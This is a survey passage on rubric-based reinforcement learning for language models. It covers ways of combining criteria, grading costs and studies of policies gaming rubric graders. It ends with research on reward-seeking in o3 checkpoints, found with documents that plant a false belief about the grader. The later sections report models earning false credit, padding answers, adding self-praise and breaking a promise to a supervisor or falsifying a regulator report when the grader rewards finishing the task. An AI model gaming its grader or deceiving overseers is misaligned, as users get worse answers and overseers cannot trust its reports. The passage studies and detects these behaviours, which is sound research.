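They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on conversation-specific criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the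 physicians' criteria.

A gate prevents this kind of compensation by removing the reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the example, a gate on the bleeding warning would reduce B's reward to 0 and its advantage to −1.39, while C's advantage would rise to −0.51.

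ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, uses softer gates. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points, for example if the answer delays urgent care.

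The table shows the average of three training runs for each method:

| How the system combined the verdicts | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

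Changing the weights didn't help. Grouping the same criteria did, although an answer can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another. A single rating worked as well as ProRubric and didn't require rewriting the rubric. None of these methods solved the problem, because every policy in the table gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so reinforcement learning was a poor choice here by that measure. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all the scoring.

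Gates also increase the effect of grader errors on the reward. If the grader overlooks the bleeding warning in answer D, the weighted sum falls from 1.0 to 0.643, but a gated reward falls to 0. Gates are therefore best reserved for criteria that the grader judges reliably.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a more selective remedy, a graph that records which criteria depend on others. For instance, if an answer recommends the wrong drug, the system can give it less credit for stating that drug's dose correctly.

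### Weights from item response theory

Fixed weights also ignore how much a verdict reveals about an answer. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right as well as how many. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a student.

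Every criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer of quality z meets the criterion is

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy improves. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero.

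Suppose five equally weighted criteria have difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and answer quality has a standard deviation of 1. Under a weighted sum, an answer that fails only the hardest criterion and one that fails only the easiest both score 0.80. Their item-response rewards are about 0.73 and 0.57, respectively. The second is lower because an otherwise good answer should rarely fail an easy criterion.

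Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, with eight answers per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the grader. The average share of rubric points rose from 70.0% to 73.8% with the weighted sum and to 75.5% with item-response rewards. Item-response rewards had no clear advantage with two other models, where the share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than with the weighted sum for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run.

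The method also assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful when they conflict, as brevity and completeness often do. It also doesn't protect essential criteria, because discrimination measures only how informative a verdict is. A safety warning can matter greatly without predicting the quality of the rest of the answer, so a medical rubric would still need a gate.

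### When every answer scores the same

With a simple pass-or-fail reward, all the answers in a group often tie, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. If each of G answers passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a tie across the whole group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight answers, the chance that all eight fail and get the same reward is 43%. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of answers had any difference in reward.

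Partial credit is the simplest remedy for groups in which every response gets the same reward. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten queries, turned their explanations into a four-criterion rubric, and combined the rubric score with a graded measure of search results. The share of groups with different rewards rose to 44%, though more than half still gave no training signal. The trained model's retrieval scores improved by up to 6.7% in relative terms.

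A rubric with several criteria automatically provides partial credit. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues wrote rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and showed the source material to the grader but not the policy. After training on these rubrics, Llama-3.1-8B earned 71.7% of the points on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that weren't derived from the documents.

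Adding criteria helps only if the answers differ on them. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. Strict gates can also increase ties. When ProRubric merged all the groups of criteria into one, so that an answer had to meet every criterion to earn anything, the answers tied in about two-thirds of the sampled groups.

Graded verdicts can separate answers that yes-or-no verdicts leave tied. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that they can also give equally weighted criteria unequal effects on the reward. If good and bad answers typically get 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first has four times the effect. Using the grader's probability of "met" as the score often adds little to a yes-or-no verdict, since confident graders give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

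Yu and colleagues widen narrow score ranges by stretching each criterion's scores within the group. A transcription with one mistake and one with ten might both score above 0.9 for similarity to the correct text, and stretching increases the gap between them. If every answer falls on the same side of a threshold, the stretched scores stay in that half of the scale, so a group of failures can't be scored as successes. But stretching is useful only if the gaps reflect real differences between answers, because normalising rewards can also amplify the grader's noise, as *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) warns.

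#### Comparing answers and adding criteria gradually

Even with partial credit, scores bunch near the top once the policy meets most of the rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) addresses this by comparing answers in pairs and changing the criteria during training.

A frozen copy of the starting model compares each answer with all the others in its group on one criterion at a time. An answer's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins, so the group average is always 0.5 however good the answers become. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. The researchers chose 100 steps because policies trained on a single criterion wrote better stories overall until about that point, then wrote worse ones even as they improved on the criterion.

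They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and compared its stories with the untrained model's on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 picks the better story:

| Reward | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons in pairs | 73.9% |

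Most of the improvement on fiction came from comparing answers in pairs. Three professional annotators, who judged 500 pairs each, preferred the full method's stories 70.5% of the time. The order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%.

On HealthBench, the gradual introduction of criteria mattered more. The full method raised the score by 14.6% and the version with absolute scores by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Health criteria are often specific enough for a grader to score an answer in isolation. Although the method used only 13 general criteria, it did slightly better than prompt-specific rubrics, which gained 13.5%. But the researchers had built those 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped.

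The comparisons are expensive, since eight answers and 13 active criteria require 364 of them for each prompt.

#### Failed criteria as hints

Another way to break a tie is to help the policy write a better answer than it would alone. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RGR-GRPO. The policy first writes seven answers. If the best one fails any criteria, the policy sees that answer and the failed criteria, then writes an improved version as the eighth. Otherwise, it writes the eighth without hints.

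The policy won't have these hints in normal use, and without them it may assign the improved answer a low probability. Bi and colleagues therefore give the answer's less probable tokens more weight in the update.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 questions in science and other subjects. These are the average scores across 12 benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.6 |
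| Check of the final answer | 52.3 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 53.7 |
| Rubric with failed criteria as hints | 55.8 |

Adding hints to the rubric reward raised the average score by 2.1 points, more than the 1.4 points gained by adding the rubric to a simple answer check. When the policy received hints even for groups that already had a perfect answer, the average fell to 53.8, so almost all of the benefit depended on giving hints selectively. The paper's reported gains of 5.4% to 8.4% over the answer check are relative, and the 7.0% gain in mathematics is about 4.6 points. The researchers reported each method's best checkpoint. All the training questions had known answers, so the result is weaker evidence for tasks such as medical advice or writing.

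### Mixing rubrics with verifiable rewards

Developers can use mechanical checks for the parts of a task that allow them, as Yu and colleagues do within a single rubric. Bansal and colleagues add a computed search score to a rubric score, using fixed weights. A simple sum like this has the weakness already described, because a high rubric score can make up for a failed check. Bi and colleagues avoid one version of the problem by giving full marks to any answer that meets all the factual criteria, even if its reasoning differs from the rubric's.

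Another option is to use different rewards for different prompts. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a reward model instead of rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts in each run, and mixed runs used half mathematics and half chat:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
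| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed, answer check for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Using the answer check raised mathematics scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points, compared with using the reward model for everything. Training on chat alone gave the best conversation scores and did nearly as well on MATH500, so a mixture helped mainly with the hardest mathematics.

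Rewards from different sources can also have very different scales. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the answer check's zeros and ones. The difference in scale matters for their algorithm, PPO, because it doesn't normalise rewards separately for each prompt. Standard GRPO does, so the difference matters mostly when both kinds of reward apply to the same answer.

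A rubric is a poor replacement for a reliable check. In preliminary coding experiments, *Before the Rollout Ends* found that rubrics from a relatively weak model could not match rewards from tests. A stronger model then used the test results to write better rubrics.

### What grading costs

Rao and Callison-Burch showed in a small experiment that rubric training can be cheap. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 80% of a set of 402 prompts with complex instructions, each with about seven expert-written criteria. At each of 50 steps, Gemini-3-Flash graded eight answers to each of 32 prompts. Grading all 12,800 answers cost about $12.

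The average score on the other 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. But Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best of ten checkpoints using those same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of answers, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. The training score also fell in the last two of the five passes through the data. The run shows that the method is affordable but provides only weak evidence that the policy improved.

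Grading can get expensive in large training runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers. Grading that many would cost about $5,000 at this experiment's price per answer, but about $700,000 at the $133.20 per 1,000 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 cost on HealthBench.

Judging all the criteria in one call saves money compared with making a separate call for each. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter grader trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter one. The grader still returns a verdict on each criterion, so developers can see where an answer lost points.

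Item response theory can also reduce the amount of grading by predicting which verdicts will be most informative. A criterion that nearly every answer meets, or nearly every answer fails, is of little use for distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Yazdani and colleagues graded the most informative criteria first and stopped after half of them. The resulting policies scored within 0.1 points of those trained with a weighted sum of every criterion. Grading was the slowest measured part of training, and halving it shortened each step by 24% to 29% on medical and science prompts.

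## How models in training game rubric graders

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies on proxy reward models and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a policy's gold score rose roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell.

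A rubric reward can diverge from quality in the same way, because of either a grader error or a rubric gap. A grader error is a wrong verdict on a criterion, such as a false credit. A rubric gap is an aspect of quality that no criterion covers. A better grader makes fewer errors but doesn't close rubric gaps. For example, if the warfarin rubric has no criterion against false claims, even a perfect grader would give full marks to an answer that meets every criterion but also includes ten invented drug interactions.

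Researchers can detect grader error by having a stronger judge apply the same rubric to the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and tracks the share of criteria that the training grader credits and the stronger judge rejects. To detect a rubric gap, researchers need judges that don't see the rubric.

### False credits under a weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-oss-120B, with everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also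 graded the policies' answers at regular checkpoints, but its grades were not used in training.

On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority vote on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-oss-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The gap was smaller on a separate set of answers marked by human experts, where GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-oss-120B scored about 80 in both, as high as the panel's members.

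To track gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and asked how many of the policy's new credits were false:

Exploitation rate = Σ w_i N_i J_i / Σ w_i N_i

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test prompts, and w_i is the weight of criterion i. N_i is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J_i is 1 if all three panel judges reject the credit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy has gained credit for four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1, and all three judges reject the credit for one of the criteria with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/12, or 25%.

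Counting only new credits separates what the policy has just learned from mistakes the grader already made when grading the untrained model. The measure is also conservative, because a credit counts as false only if no panel judge supports it.

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% at the first checkpoint to 65% at the end of training in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical grader also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

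A grader that agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts could still have a starting rate of 39% because most verdicts should have been "not met". By the panel's count, the untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available points, so even a modest number of wrong credits made up a large share of all credits. The strong grader matched human experts as well as the panel did, so some of the cases behind its 15% to 21% rate may be the panel's errors.

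Training with the weak grader still improved the medical policy, though the policy later lost part of the gain. The panel's average score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. The decline didn't show in the weak grader's own scores, which kept rising until the last checkpoints.

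### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations for each one and described in a sentence what the training grader had failed to check. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types. The examples here apply the types to the warfarin question:

| Type of false credit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a bleeding warning and a safer painkiller, and the answer gives only the warning |
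| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to advise against ibuprofen, and the answer only describes how it irritates the stomach |
| Something related counts as the exact point | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and the answer says that medicines can interact |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-oss-120B, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The policies therefore seem to have increasingly exploited the same weaknesses rather than discovering new ones. In about a third of the false credits, the grader credited a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one. This supports the advice to write atomic criteria, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether splitting the criteria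 would have prevented these errors.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its context.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then compute how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric:

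Gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

If an answer's log-probability averages −1.0 per token without the rubric and −0.7 with it, its gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

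Within each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping where the training grader's score was highest.

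The measure relies on the policy being able to write good answers when given the rubric, which it could do even before training. With the medical criteria in its instructions, the untrained model scored 0.75 by the panel's count, about twice the highest score the weak-grader run reached without them. Much of the policy's shortfall came from not knowing which points the rubric covered, rather than from being unable to make them.

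### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the rubrics themselves had gaps. They compared answers from the final policy of the medical run with the strong grader against the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the pairs both with and without the rubrics. In the test without rubrics, the panel saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

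With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The ratings explain the reversal. This table shows how they changed from the untrained model to the trained policy, both on these prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Change on the 500 prompts | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
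| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but were longer, less focused and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics rewarded. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

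The policy improved on presence criteria, which carried more of the weight, meeting 27.6% of them before training and 42.5% after. Its score on absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20). The share of claims that were false did not rise with the presence score, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims.

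The self-internalization gap did not reveal this decline. Under the strong grader, it kept improving until the end of training, as expected if it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written for the rubric. It can help detect grader error, but not flaws in the rubric itself.

#### How strong the evidence for a rubric gap is

No doctor compared the two sets of answers. The judges agreed with human experts on single criteria, but they may not weigh accuracy, length and coverage as a doctor or patient would. Their instructions also amounted to a short generic rubric that favoured the untrained model's style. Conciseness was one of the five qualities, and the judges had to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but judges without such an instruction might have preferred the trained policy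 more often.

The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that gave a clear result both with and without rubrics. The difference more likely comes from the prompts than from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria, but this can't explain the smaller drop in the ratings because the policy did not train on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them.

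Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the effect could vary with a different random seed. The evidence for the proposed cause is also only correlational. A direct test would train two policies on the same prompts, one with the existing rubric weights and one with more weight on errors and padding. Mahmoud and colleagues leave this test to future work.

The decline in answer quality is more certain than its size. All three judges rated the trained policy lower for accuracy, conciseness and relevance, and the rubric-free comparison favoured the untrained model in all four main runs. Using the strong grader instead of the weak one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so grader error caused part of the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar pattern with a different policy and test, in which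 coverage of medical criteria rose while the appropriateness of the answers fell.

### How training can tolerate errors and still reward gaming

These results seem to contradict *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, in which most policies improved despite frequent grader errors, although very weak graders could do harm. Part of the explanation is that random errors cancel out during training, unlike errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

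Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied both kinds on short programming problems. A policy's reward was the share of three tests that its program passed, so the researchers had an exact score to compare with a corrupted one. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they made one random draw and, with probability p, reversed the test results of every answer to it.

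As with single verdicts reversed at random, this multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p, which weakens it but leaves its direction unchanged when p is below one half. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy stayed within 1 point of its error-free score when p was 20% or less and within about 2 points at 30%, but its score dropped substantially at 40%. The smaller differences are within the uncertainty, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

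The result changed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the judge's scores and the true scores come from different prompts. But we would expect the judge's scores to rise as the true score falls if the policy learns which faulty programs the judge accepts.

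The comparison also depends on what counts as success. Plesner's policy with the small judge still finished well above its starting score of 48.7%, and the weak-grader medical policy finished above its starting point on HealthBench, even though most of its latest credits were false. Comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that training had tolerated the errors, but checking the grader's verdicts as well would reveal extensive gaming. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* scored its finished policies on rubrics, so its results could not reveal a rubric gap. The strong-grader medical policy was also a success when judged by rubric scores.

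### Planting a known bias in the grader

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, and no one has a perfect score to compare it with, so it is hard to tell when gaming began or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding known biases to a grader. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

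R = clean score + α × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric grader and normally lies between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and to 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, so the feature added as much reward as half of a full rubric score.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with explicit requirements. They tested four features on each: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They counted gaming as having begun when the reward exceeded the clean score by a set margin and the feature appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

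Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. The last column gives the finished policy's score on a test of the same kind of task, HealthBench itself or the instruction-following test IFBench:

| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Set phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
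| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Set words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every policy that gamed its grader scored lower than the policy trained without a bonus, and four of the six scored lower than the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on both tests.

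The other two settings, a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, showed no gaming. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in the policy's answers. This fits the training algorithm, which can only reinforce a feature that some answers already have.

#### What predicted the start of gaming

The odds ratio in the table measures how closely a feature went together with good answers during the first 60 steps, before gaming began in any run. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

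Odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among other answers

In each group of answers, the odds of a feature are the share of answers with it divided by the share without it. If 30% of good answers and 20% of the others end with "feel free to ask", the odds are 0.43 and 0.25, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

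On each task, gaming began earlier when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. If a friendly closing often accompanies good advice, it becomes more common along with the advice, and the bonus then becomes the main force increasing it. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the ordinary reward initially discouraged it.

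The evidence for this predictor is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. It rests on six runs, and their checks with other bonus sizes partly contradict it. They repeated two settings with α at 0.3 and at 1.0. Both times, the set phrases on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format on VerInstruct, yet gaming with the phrases began much earlier. It began at step 133 compared with 316 for the smaller bonus, and at step 70 compared with 262 for the larger one. The order also reverses for the standard bonus if the ratio covers only the first 30 steps. The ratio may help compare features within one task, but it did not reliably predict the order in which gaming began across tasks.

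Gaming spread faster when the policy could easily produce the feature. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the set phrases every time, the warm tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95.0% of the time, but the three-part format only 66.0% of the time. With the standard bonus, the share of top-scoring answers on HealthBench that contained the set phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share that used the three-part format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on that speed.

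These step counts don't show how soon gaming would start in an ordinary run, because a real bias is unlikely to be worth half the rubric and several biases usually act together. The clean grader is also a language model and could have its own biases, though in a small check its scores differed from two researchers' ratings by only 0.095 on average.

### Finding the onset in the training logs

Developers who train with an ordinary grader have no clean score, so they would have to find gaming in the logs. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to do this and tested it on the six runs with gaming. The agent could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards at each step, but not the clean score, the bonus or the feature that earned it.

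The agent first compares answers from early and late in training and looks for a habit that has become common. It then writes code to count the habit at several training steps, narrows the search to the period when the count rises, and reads high-scoring answers from around then. If these checks don't confirm any suspected habit, it finishes without raising an alert.

The table compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The error is the distance between the estimated and actual onset, added up over the runs in which the detector found gaming. The costs are averages over four of the runs:

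| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

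The specialised agent's estimates of when gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Gaming developed so gradually in that run that the 12 threshold combinations gave onsets from step 301 to 443, so the agent's estimate is defensible. In the other five runs, it was within 16 steps.

It was less reliable at naming the cause. In the HealthBench run with set phrases, it was only 5 steps off but identified the problem as growing length, although it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. A developer would still need to read the answers before changing the reward.

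The test is also easier than the real task in two ways. All six logs contained gaming, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming. Each log also contained one planted habit visible on the surface of the text. A gradual increase in false medical claims, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, would be much harder to count.

### When a model acts on what the grader rewards

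None of the gaming described so far requires the policy to have any concept of a grader. More worryingly, a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

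In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model noted the conflict in its reasoning and answered 4.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want. Reading the model's reasoning helps only when the model mentions the grader there. Testing the model by telling it in a prompt what the grader prefers can also fail, because a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader and measured how much the model's behaviour changed.

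#### The contrastive method

The researchers began with a harmless choice: Python programmers can build a list with either a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a fictional world where OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. They then trained a model further on these documents, which gave it this false belief, in the sense that it could recall the claim and act on it later. The documents described only which code the grader scored higher, not how any model behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

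Telling a model only that the grader likes comprehensions isn't enough, however, because the model may infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early tests, so they added documents saying that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, had the opposite preference. They then trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped.

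*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, defines the result as

Grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops − rate of comprehensions when the preferences are swapped

If the two copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. To average across tasks, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

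#### Results on o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. They tested three choices of programming style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later checkpoints had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

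The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped the two. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

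| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying a report to a regulator, and the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

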